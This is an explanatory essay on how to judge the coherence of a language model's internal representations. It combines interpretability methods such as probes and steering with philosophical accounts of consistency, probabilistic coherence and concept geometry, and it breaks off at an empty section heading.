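# Whether an AI System's Internal Representations Are Coherent, and How That Could Be Judged

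## What a model represents and how researchers read it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It does this through a long chain of arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on enormous amounts of writing. Along the way, the network computes many intermediate states, some of which seem to represent things such as the grammatical number of a noun, the position in a board game, or the location of a city. A model's internal representations are coherent to the extent that these states fit and support one another. If a model places Lyon in France when the prompt is about trains but in Italy when it is about restaurants, its representations are incoherent, at least if its internal states represent what they appear to.

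*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and justifies its choice. The justification may have little to do with the processing that produced the recommendation. To find out, researchers need a way to read the model's internal states and reasons to trust that reading.

### From text to probabilities

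Suppose someone types "New Orleans is in". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The pieces don't always mean anything by themselves. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers with thousands of entries in real models. At this stage the vector for "Orleans" is the same whatever word comes before it.

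The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately and passes the result to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of input.

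The prediction comes only from the last layer's vector for the last token. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, any information in the prompt that bears on the next word must therefore reach that vector. A final step converts this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability here and "banana" a very low one. To write more than one word, the program picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

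A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, whereas its activations exist only for the computation at hand. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with a person who believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, but only sometimes thinks about it. The weights would hold the lasting belief, and the activations would hold the passing thought.

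Developers train a model by giving it the beginning of an existing passage and adjusting its weights slightly, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Later rounds push the model towards answers that people rate highly. The prediction stage does not directly reward a true picture of the world, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) lists among the initial reasons for scepticism. But the goal of a process does not determine how a system reaches it. Herrmann and Levinstein note that natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps. Whether a model does anything similar depends on how it works internally.

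### What makes a state a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". Judging consistency requires a stricter notion. An example in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word, shows why. On the most permissive reading, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is, because the two correlate. But heart rate also rises when someone climbs the stairs, and that rise is not a mistake about how excited they are.

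A correlate carries information, and information has an exact measure. Write $Z$ for a property of the input and $R$ for an internal state. The information that $R$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(R;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $Z$ and $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $R$. If half of a model's inputs are in English and half in French, $H(Z)$ is one bit. An activation that settles the language carries the whole bit, and one that leaves the odds even carries nothing.

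This condition is easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, the activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does.

Processing cannot add information that was missing from the input, but the layers can change the format of the information. Baker and colleagues observe that the signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that later stages of the visual system have to unpack before they can use it.

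So a representation needs more than information. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adapts conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science to language models. For activations to represent a property, they must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to get the property wrong. Harding gives a hypothetical example in which BERT, an early language model, misjudges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Someone might explain the mistake by saying that BERT takes "waltzes" for a verb, but this makes sense only if some internal state can be wrong about a part of speech. On Harding's account, an activation is incorrect when it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks.

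Measures of information cannot detect such errors. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach for a cup on the wrong side, but according to Baker and colleagues, the visual system still carries just as much information about the cup's location.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires that a system be able to exploit the information and that the state play a causal part in robust behaviour. He leaves the possibility of error out of the definition because a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation. For example, a map of Toronto that is right only about the highways still serves a driver who stays on them. This seems correct as a point about explaining success, but the example still involves error, since the map is wrong about most of the city. Questions of consistency also require the possibility of error, because a state that could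 not be false could not conflict with anything.

### Answers and activations

Researchers have two ways to find out what a model represents, which Chalmers calls behavioural and mechanistic interpretability. Behavioural work varies the prompts and compares the answers, while mechanistic work examines the computation that turns a prompt into an answer.

A model's answers are easier to collect than evidence of its inner workings, but many different inner workings can produce the same answers. Yetman illustrates this with Maha, who is driving home along a memorised route when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, and who arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. If she had failed, she might still have had an excellent map but met a closed road. In a real case, BERT did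 well on a common test of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by treating a sentence as implied whenever all its words appeared in the premise. It failed on examples where that shortcut gives the wrong result.

Experimenters can make people's answers more informative by attaching money to them. For example, they can offer a person a choice between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does, and learn which event the person thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers with access to a model's internals can see every number in the computation, change any of them, and restart from exactly the same state, which no psychologist can do with a person.

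### Probes and steering

A model's activations are unlabeled numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a chosen property from them. To learn whether the first layer of an English-French translation model carries information about the language of the input, a researcher collects that layer's activations for many texts and labels each with the right language. The researcher trains the probe to predict the language from the activations alone, then tests it on new texts. If it does well, the activations carry that information. Harding makes this precise by showing that the probe's average error, measured in the right units, can never fall below $H(Z \mid R)$, the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. A low error therefore guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information, but the information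 may be present even when the error is high, because a better probe might have found it.

Steering means changing a model's activations to see how its output changes. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" after "I ate these". A researcher who has located what looks like the representation of grammatical number edits it from plural to singular and lets the computation continue. If "apple" becomes the likelier word, the model was using that representation.

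The two methods complement each other, because a successful probe does not by itself show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The probe may instead compute that information itself. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error of only 1.7 per cent. In principle, however, a probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training, recover the list of moves from the activations, and work out the board from them. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple. They also run control tasks, in which they give words random labels. A probe that learns those labels too is probably memorising.

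A simple probe can still mislead. It may detect a property that only correlates with the intended one, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). It may also read information from the activations that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' activations, but replacing those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' activations changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

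The same gap appears with truth, which matters more here. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements and broke it down into simpler components of the model's activations. Switching off the components most closely aligned with the probe had a modest effect on the model's behaviour. When the selection also accounted for how active the components were, switching them off flipped the behaviour 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often. The probe helped locate the components that drove the behaviour, but its weights alone did not identify them.

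When the researchers edited the activations that represented a square in Othello-GPT, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when those moves were illegal on the real board. This result is much better evidence than the 1.7 per cent figure.

Steering also has a weakness, because one activation carries information about many properties. Harding considers the sentence "The man with the children ... at us", where BERT must choose between "waves" and "wave". BERT may rely on both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. An edit meant to erase information about number could also damage information about structure, and the researcher would then attribute the change in output to the wrong property.

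### Why consistency needs an interpretation

Imagine a simplified Othello model in which the first number of an activation is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. Suppose one activation begins with 1 and another with −1. The activations differ, but they contradict each other only if both first numbers represent the colour of the same square at the same point in the game. If one activation comes from two moves later, a capture, which turns a disc over, would explain the difference. If it comes from a layer where the first number represents something else, the two do not disagree. Identical activations would not guarantee agreement either, since the same numbers may represent different things in different layers.

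Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this distinction to neural networks, where an activation is a vehicle and what it stands for, such as a dog's head in a picture, is the content. Activations can contradict each other only in what they are taken to stand for, so an evaluator has to interpret them before judging whether they are consistent. Harding makes the related point that a single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. The evaluator has to choose that decoding, and a different choice may lead to a different verdict.

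How much interpretation is enough? A list of active concepts will not do. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, Chalmers observes, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Consistency requires contents that can be true or false. These need not resemble sentences, because a map can also be wrong about where things are. It matters, too, what the system does with a content. A person who thinks the day is dry can suppose that it is raining, in order to work out whether the match would go ahead, without any inconsistency. The same pair of contents would be a contradiction if the person believed both. (This is one reason why Herrmann and Levinstein set further conditions before they count a state as belief-like.)

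Once an evaluator has an interpretation, they can check whether the model categorizes the same thing the same way when the wording or the task changes. For example, it should treat "waltzes" as a noun wherever the word is used as one. They can also check whether the relations the model infers between things are consistent. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model handles "A is B" competently but fails with "B is A", although the two identity statements must be both true or both false.

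The third is the model's picture of a whole domain, its world model, which covers the states the domain can be in and the ways one state can follow another. High accuracy on each part does not guarantee an accurate whole. An Othello board has sixty-four squares, so an error rate of 1.7 per cent per square averages about one wrong square per position. Some of those errors may come from the probe rather than the model. Even so, one wrong disc can make a legal move illegal or produce a position that no game of Othello could reach.

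## What consistency and coherence mean

Beliefs may contradict one another, the believer's confidence in them may break the laws of probability, or they may have nothing to do with each other. Philosophers have separate standards for these faults, listed here in rough order of strength: logical consistency, probabilistic coherence, mutual support among claims, and the unity of a whole system. The order is rough because the standards don't all apply to the same thing. For example, consistency is a property of claims, while probabilistic coherence is a property of credences, which are degrees of belief given as numbers from 0 to 1.

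### Logical consistency

A set of claims is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is not in France" are inconsistent as they stand. "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Italy" are inconsistent only if we also assume that no city is in both countries, which most people do without noticing.

Checking claims only in pairs can miss an inconsistency among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example with three claims about height. One is that Jane is taller than Martha, another that Martha is taller than Karen, and the last that Karen is taller than Jane. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three.

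Checking whether a set of claims is consistent quickly becomes harder as the set grows. The standard method is a truth table, which has one row for every way of making the basic claims true or false. Two claims need four rows, while 138 claims need $2^{138}$, a number with 42 digits. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, quotes the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's estimate that a computer would need twenty billion years to check 138 claims this way, even if it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Other methods can often skip most of the rows, but no known method is fast for every set.

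Logical consistency also has no degrees. A set of a thousand claims is inconsistent whether it contains one contradiction or hundreds. And it doesn't depend on confidence, although people are much surer of some beliefs than of others.

### Probabilistic coherence

Credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Write $P(X)$ for someone's credence in the claim $X$. The axioms, as Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, states them, are:

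1. $P(X) \geq 0$ for every claim $X$.
2. $P(T) = 1$ for every tautology $T$, which is a claim that is true by logic alone, such as "it will rain or it won't".
3. $P(X \text{ or } Y) = P(X) + P(Y)$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ cannot both be true.

It follows that the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1, since exactly one of them must be true. It also follows that nobody should be more confident of a claim than of something it implies. Suppose someone knows that Lyon is in France, and has a credence of 0.6 that a certain restaurant is in Lyon but only 0.5 that it is in France. Both claims about the restaurant could be true, so they are consistent, but the credences are incoherent.

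Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so she breaks the axioms of probability. The best-known argument that this is a mistake is the Dutch book argument, which treats a credence as a price. If Nora's credence in rain is 0.7, she should regard 70 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. She should also be willing to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it stays dry. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back one dollar, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

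Credences that add up to too little also expose Nora to a sure loss. If hers were 0.5 and 0.3, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for 80 cents and collect a dollar. Violating the other axioms leads to similar losses. Someone with a credence below 1 in a tautology would sell a bet that is certain to win for less than it pays out, and someone with a negative credence would pay another person to take a bet that cannot cost that person anything. According to the Dutch book theorem, if a set of betting prices violates the axioms, some combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

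The argument also needs the converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. If the prices obey the axioms, no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Hájek thinks philosophers often neglect this half of the argument. Without it, people who obey the axioms might also be open to a sure loss, and then the threat of one would be no reason to obey them.

The step from bets to beliefs faces several objections. A credence may differ from a betting price, because someone who needs a dollar for the bus might gamble at terrible odds to get it without being confident of winning. Bets can also interfere with each other. Hájek imagines being confident both that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes the second a worse one. Nora can also refuse to bet, and even if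 she does lose money, that may show only that she is imprudent. Hájek borrows David Christensen's example of a "Bayesian Thought Police" that tortures anyone who violates the axioms. People would have a good practical reason to obey, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with their beliefs.

These objections are even stronger for a language model, which has no use for money. The best reply is that the loss shows an underlying inconsistency. Nora can work out that the two bets together are worth exactly $1, yet by her credences they are worth $1.20. She would be valuing the same thing in two different ways even if nobody ever offered her a bet. This reply still assumes that a pair of bets is worth the sum of their separate values, which seems fair for small bets on the weather, but not for someone who is a dollar short of a bus fare.

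*Should we agree?* (2022) distinguishes betting arguments from epistemic utility arguments, which evaluate credences by how good they are as beliefs. One natural way to do this is to measure how far the credences are from the truth. The same idea can be used to measure incoherence.

### Degrees of incoherence

Nora could repair her credences by moving to any pair that adds up to 1. To find the nearest one, measure the distance from her credences to the pair $x$ and $1-x$ by squaring the two changes and adding them:

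$$(0.7 - x)^2 + (0.5 - (1 - x))^2.$$

This is smallest at $x = 0.6$, where it equals 0.02. So the nearest coherent credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain.

These are also more accurate. Count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and measure the error of each pair by squaring its distance from those values:

| Credences | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
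| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 whatever the weather, so Nora can improve her accuracy without learning anything about it. But making her forecasts coherent removes only the part of her error that comes from incoherence, so 0.6 could still be a poor forecast. If she lives in a desert, 0.1 and 0.9 would probably be much better.

Incoherence therefore comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. That person would lose two cents, compared with Nora's twenty. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, at a squared distance of 0.0002.

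Nora is more incoherent by both measures, but she is ten times worse by guaranteed loss and a hundred times worse by squared distance. The nearest coherent pair also depends on the measure. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, then 0.7 and 0.3 is exactly as close to Nora's credences as 0.6 and 0.4. An evaluator who measures losses must also fix the size of the bets, because doubling the stakes doubles the loss. A number for how incoherent a system is therefore means little unless the evaluator says how they measured it.

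A language model could make Nora's mistake even though its probabilities for the next token add up to 1 for any single prompt. A credence in a claim and a credence in its negation would normally come from two different prompts, and nothing in the arithmetic makes those credences agree. It is also unclear whether the axioms apply to the model at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish an irrational system, which violates norms that apply to it, from an arational one, such as a toaster, to which those norms don't apply. They argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others.

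### Mutual support

The axioms limit how someone can combine credences, but they don't require the claims to be related. Many philosophers have wanted a notion of coherence that requires the claims to support one another.

A. C. Ewing's 1934 definition required a coherent set of claims to be consistent and each claim to follow logically from the rest. Few sets of ordinary beliefs meet this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a lot of money the next day. These claims fit together well, but none of them follows from the other two. C. I. Lewis's 1946 definition handles this case better because it requires only that each claim be more probable if the others are true. John's gun and his deposit make it more probable that he was at the scene.

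Lewis's condition is either met or not, but support also comes in degrees. In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed to measure it for two claims by

$$S(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A) \times P(B)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that both claims would be true if they were independent, meaning that the truth of one made no difference to the probability of the other. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ each have a probability of 0.5, and that the probability of both being true is 0.4. If they were independent, it would be $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Shogenji's measure is therefore $0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6$, so learning $B$ makes $A$ 1.6 times as probable, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. A value of 1 means that neither claim affects the other's probability, a value below 1 means that each makes the other less probable, and 0 means that the probability of both being true is zero.

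A rival measure, which David Glass and Erik Olsson each proposed in 2002, looks at how much the two claims overlap:

$$O(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A \text{ or } B)}.$$

In the same example, the probability that at least one claim is true is $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the overlap is $0.4 / 0.6$, or about 0.67. The highest possible overlap is 1, which occurs when two claims are true in exactly the same circumstances.

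The overlap measure and Shogenji's measure can give different results when witnesses agree. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. One pair of witnesses both say that John did it, and another pair both say that it was John, Paul or Mary. Both pairs score 1 on the overlap measure, because the witnesses in each pair agree completely. On Shogenji's measure, the first pair scores $0.1 / 0.01 = 10$ and the second scores $0.3 / 0.09$, or about 3.3, because the first pair agree on something more specific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson suggested that there are two concepts here, with the overlap measuring how far claims agree and Shogenji's ratio measuring how striking their agreement is.

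This seems right for pairs of witnesses, but the difference matters more when one claim explains others. Suppose someone hears that an animal called Tweety is a bird, that Tweety cannot fly, and then that Tweety is a penguin. The third claim explains how the first two can both be true, so it ought to increase coherence. Suppose also that Tweety comes from an invented population of 1,000 animals, in which 500 are birds, 500 cannot fly, 20 are birds that cannot fly, and 10 of those 20 are penguins. For the first two claims, Shogenji's measure is $0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08$. Adding the third claim multiplies the denominator by its probability, 0.01, and the measure rises to $0.01 / 0.0025 = 4$. But the overlap falls from about 0.02 to about 0.01. This overlap measure can never rise when a claim is added, because an extra claim cannot make it more probable that all are true or less probable that at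 least one is. Jakob Koscholke and Michael Schippers raised this objection in 2015 and later developed a version of the overlap measure that avoids it.

Other measures average many relations of support. Branden Fitelson's 2003 measure includes the support that groups of claims within the set give one another, whereas Lewis considered only the support that each claim receives from all the rest. This captures more of the structure, but the number of judgments required grows quickly with the number of claims. Ten claims contain 57,002 ordered pairs of non-overlapping groups, and each pair requires a judgment of support. Philosophers have not agreed on a best measure.

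All of these measures need probabilities that are already coherent. Suppose someone gives $A$ and $B$ a credence of 0.5 each, but gives "$A$ and $B$" a credence of 0.6. Shogenji's measure is then 2.4, which looks like strong support. But coherent credences would give at most 2 here, because "$A$ and $B$" cannot be more probable than $A$ alone. Part of the apparent support therefore comes from a mistake about probability. An evaluator should test credences against the probability axioms before using them to measure support.

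### The unity of a whole system

Claims can support one another within small groups that have nothing to do with each other. A person might have one tightly argued set of views about chess and another about local politics. Is the whole thing coherent? Laurence BonJour addressed this in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), where he gave five conditions for the coherence of a system of beliefs:

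1. The system must be logically consistent.
2. The more probabilistically consistent it is, the more coherent it is.
3. Inferential connections between beliefs add to its coherence, and more of them, or stronger ones, add more.
4. It loses coherence to the extent that it splits into parts with few inferential connections between them.
5. Unexplained anomalies in what the person believes reduce its coherence.

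Hauptli illustrates a failure of what BonJour calls "probabilistic consistency" with someone who believes a claim and also believes that it is extremely improbable. Both beliefs could be true, since improbable things happen, but the second is a reason to doubt the first. Probabilistic consistency in this sense is different from obeying the axioms of probability.

The other three conditions go beyond consistency of either kind. BonJour gives special weight to explanations, which he calls "inferential connections of a particularly pervasive kind", because a good scientific explanation traces many different events back to a few principles. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, connects beliefs about falling apples with beliefs about tides and the orbits of planets. But he doesn't think every useful connection is an explanation. If a mouse sits three feet from the foot of a four-foot pole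 with an owl on top, we can use Pythagoras's theorem to infer that the owl is five feet from the mouse. This inference connects the beliefs without explaining why the owl is that far away.

BonJour does not say how to combine the conditions, so his list doesn't settle which of two systems is more coherent overall if one has more connections but also more anomalies. Size is also a problem, because larger systems have room for more connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs. This only partly corrects for size. If every belief is connected to every other, a system of ten beliefs has 45 connections, or 4.5 per belief, while a system of a hundred has 4,950, or 49.5 per belief. Dividing by the number of possible connections would give both systems the same score, but would make it very hard for a large body of knowledge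 to score well, since most facts have no bearing on most others.

Could a single measure of support replace the whole list? *A graded Bayesian coherence notion* argues that the existing measures assume an unnatural picture of a belief system. It instead describes the system by conditional degrees of belief, such as how confident someone would be of $A$ given $B$, and uses these to formalise the main idea of BonJour's account. This is promising because conditional degrees of belief are a natural way to describe inferential connections.

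BonJour gave up his coherence theory of justification in 1999, as *Coherentism* recounts. But someone who doubts that coherence justifies anything or is evidence of truth can still use his list to describe what coherence is.

### Unrelated truths

A long list of unrelated facts is consistent, because all of them are true. It might include that copper conducts electricity, that Mozart was born in Salzburg and that Lyon is in France. Someone could also have coherent credences in these facts. Yet it would be odd to call the list a coherent system, because the facts have no bearing on each other.

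Shogenji's measure handles this fairly well. It gives independent facts a score of exactly 1, which means that they neither support nor undermine each other. The overlap measure does worse. With ten independent claims at a probability of 0.9 each, the probability that all are true is about 0.35 and the probability that at least one is true is almost 1, so the overlap is about 0.35. At 0.99 each, the overlap rises to about 0.90 only because the person is surer of the claims, which are still independent.

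The list is not very coherent by BonJour's conditions, as expected, because its parts are unconnected. But this is a fault in the believer only where there are connections to find, as when someone knows Newton's theory and the times of the tides but never uses the theory to understand the tides. Mozart's birthplace has nothing to do with copper, so leaving those beliefs unconnected is not a fault.

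### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a harder case. An author believes every claim in her book. But readers have always found mistakes in her earlier books, so she says in the preface that this one surely contains some too. Her beliefs are inconsistent, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is false. Yet she seems entirely reasonable, and more so than an author who thinks she has made no mistakes.

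Credences help to explain why. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and she gives each a credence of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05, so she should have a credence of about 0.95 that the book contains an error. These credences obey the axioms perfectly. The inconsistency appears only when she turns high credences into plain beliefs. (It matters that the claims are independent. If they all stood or fell together, she could be 99 per cent sure of the whole book, and the preface would be too modest.)

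Makinson's author is confident of each claim in her book, but this doesn't commit her to being confident that all of them are true together. *Logic of the preface paradox* (Jacquette, 2008) makes her sound worse than she is by describing her as thinking it highly probable that everything in the book is true and also highly probable that it contains errors. That would be Nora's mistake, since the two credences would add up to more than 1.

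Makinson's answer is that each of her beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admits a "perhaps unwelcome" implication, which is that she must change some of her beliefs to make the set rational. It is unclear which ones she should change, because she has good evidence for the preface and no evidence against any particular claim in the book. If she dropped a claim at random to restore consistency, she would probably drop a true one. This is a strong reason not to require her beliefs to be consistent, at least when they fall short of certainty.

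The case is also a problem for measures of support. The claims and the preface cannot all be true, so their joint probability is 0. Shogenji's measure and the overlap measure therefore both give the author's beliefs a score of 0, the same score they give someone who believes that it is raining and that it isn't. Checking only part of the set would not reveal the conflict either. If any one of the book's claims is left out, the remaining claims and the preface can all be true, because the omitted claim could be the mistake.

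### What to ask of a finite system

A language model can answer questions on far more subjects than one author can write about. If it gave a credence of 0.99 to each of a million claims, and these credences were well calibrated, about 10,000 of the claims would be false. Like Makinson's author, a chatbot is justified in warning its users that some of its answers are wrong.

The philosopher Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes against BonJour, doubts that any human being's beliefs are consistent. If coherence requires consistency, then probably nobody has a coherent system of beliefs, and we can't use the word "coherent" to distinguish careful thinkers from confused ones.

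Replacing beliefs with credences avoids the problem raised by the preface paradox, but it doesn't make perfect coherence possible. The probability axioms require a credence of 1 in every tautology, including formulas so long that nobody has worked out that they are tautologies. Hájek says the ideal suits "logically omniscient agents" rather than humans. A finite reasoner that is unsure about one of these long tautologies breaks an axiom, even though its uncertainty is sensible.

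Asking how bad an inconsistency is makes more sense than asking only whether one exists. A contradiction between two simple claims about the same city is worse than one that appears only when someone combines 300 claims. Credences of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation are less worrying than credences of 0.7 and 0.5. The severity also depends on how far an error spreads. In classical logic, every claim follows from a contradiction, but a finite system draws only some of the possible conclusions, so a contradiction about one topic may never affect the rest.

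Finally, an evaluator can look at how a system responds when a question exposes a conflict. Inconsistencies and anomalies often lead people to improve their theories, so a system that never met any might have stopped learning. If a system has stored both that Lyon is in France and that Lyon is in Italy, it should drop one when a question involves both. Continuing to use both is a much more serious problem than having stored them.

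## Whether a model sorts things into categories consistently

A model that calls dolphins mammals when a pupil asks and fish when a cook asks has put the same animal in two incompatible categories. Rewording a question, or surrounding it with irrelevant text, should not change the answer. (A model could meet this requirement by ignoring all evidence, which would be a different fault.)

Categories should also nest. A model is inconsistent if it accepts that dogs are mammals and that mammals are animals but denies that dogs are animals. Credences should follow the same order, so the model should be at least as confident that a creature is an animal as that it is a mammal.

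Finally, properties should pass from a category to its members, although most everyday generalisations have exceptions. "Birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" are inconsistent only if the first claim means that every bird flies. People usually mean something weaker, such as that a bird flies unless there is reason to think otherwise. So a model should predict that an unfamiliar bird flies, and drop that prediction if the bird turns out to be a penguin. It should still predict that the penguin has feathers, and not become less confident that robins fly.

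### Categories as regions and as directions

To look for these properties in a model's activations, researchers need some idea of what a category is inside a network. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises one proposal, from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. In his account, things that resemble each other lie close together in a space, and a concept is a region of that space. For example, "red" is a region in a space of colours.

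On this account, a model treats mammals as animals if its mammal region lies inside its animal region. The account also allows exceptions, because the region for flying things can cover most of the bird region and leave out the part that contains penguins. The model would be inconsistent if part of the mammal region lay outside the animal region, or if an item crossed a boundary when only the wording changed. The activation for "dolphin" naturally differs from one sentence to the next, so movement alone is not a fault.

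Nesting can break if each item is assigned to the category with the nearest centre, which is a natural way to draw the boundaries. Suppose one dimension measures how fishlike an animal looks, from 0 to 10, and that mammals average 2, fish average 10, and whales and dolphins average 8. A dolphin at 8 is assigned to the whales and dolphins. But if the choice is between mammals and fish, it is assigned to the fish, because it is 2 from their average and 6 from the mammals' average. The same rule therefore puts the dolphin in a subgroup of the mammals and also outside the mammals.

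Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent a category by a vector instead. Write $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ for two of these vectors. According to their theory,

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives zero when two vectors are at right angles. So the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals is at right angles to the direction that makes something an animal. If vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, "animal" might be (3, 0), "mammal" (3, 2) and "bird" (3, −2). Going from mammal to bird changes only the second number, so the result is still fully an animal. If "mammal" were (1, 2) instead, the product would be −6, and nesting would fail because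 making something a mammal would make it less of an animal.

A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one corner for each alternative. The theory also predicts the same score on a category's vector for every member of the category, as Park and colleagues explain in their conference slides. A penguin would then be exactly as much a bird as a robin is, whereas on the region account the robin could be nearer the centre of the bird region.

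### Right angles everywhere

Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to estimate vectors for 957 concepts in Google's model Gemma. They reported that the results supported their theory. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and found similar right angles and polytopes. The vectors for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even random, untrained token vectors produced polytopes for the animal categories.

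This happens partly because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This version of Gemma has 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.022, which corresponds to just over one degree from a right angle. Park and colleagues also rescale the token vectors before comparing them, which brings the angles between them closer to 90 degrees.

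Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, "a" to "f", whose vectors are all at right angles to each other. They declare "a", "b" and "c" to be "bleggs", and "a" to be a special kind of blegg called a "lant". Suppose each token vector has length 1, and the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three members. Its dot products with "lant" and with itself are then both 1/3. The vector for "blegg" is therefore at right angles to the difference between the "lant" and "blegg" vectors, as the theory requires, even though the categories are arbitrary. Right angles are thus poor evidence that a model has hierarchical categories, though it may still have them.

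Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace a hierarchy in models' word vectors to patterns in language. Words that are close together in WordNet's tree of concepts tend to occur near each other in text. In the curve Nava and Wyart fitted to one set of words, each extra step between two words in the tree reduces their association by about 70 per cent. They prove that under mild conditions this is enough to organise the vectors hierarchically. The broadest differences between vectors separate large branches, such as plants and animals, and the next ones separate smaller branches, such as birds and fish. They found this hierarchy in both Gemma and word2vec, a much simpler system that only learns which words occur together. The vectors can therefore form a hierarchy without any mechanism that uses it to draw inferences.

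### Reading and changing a category

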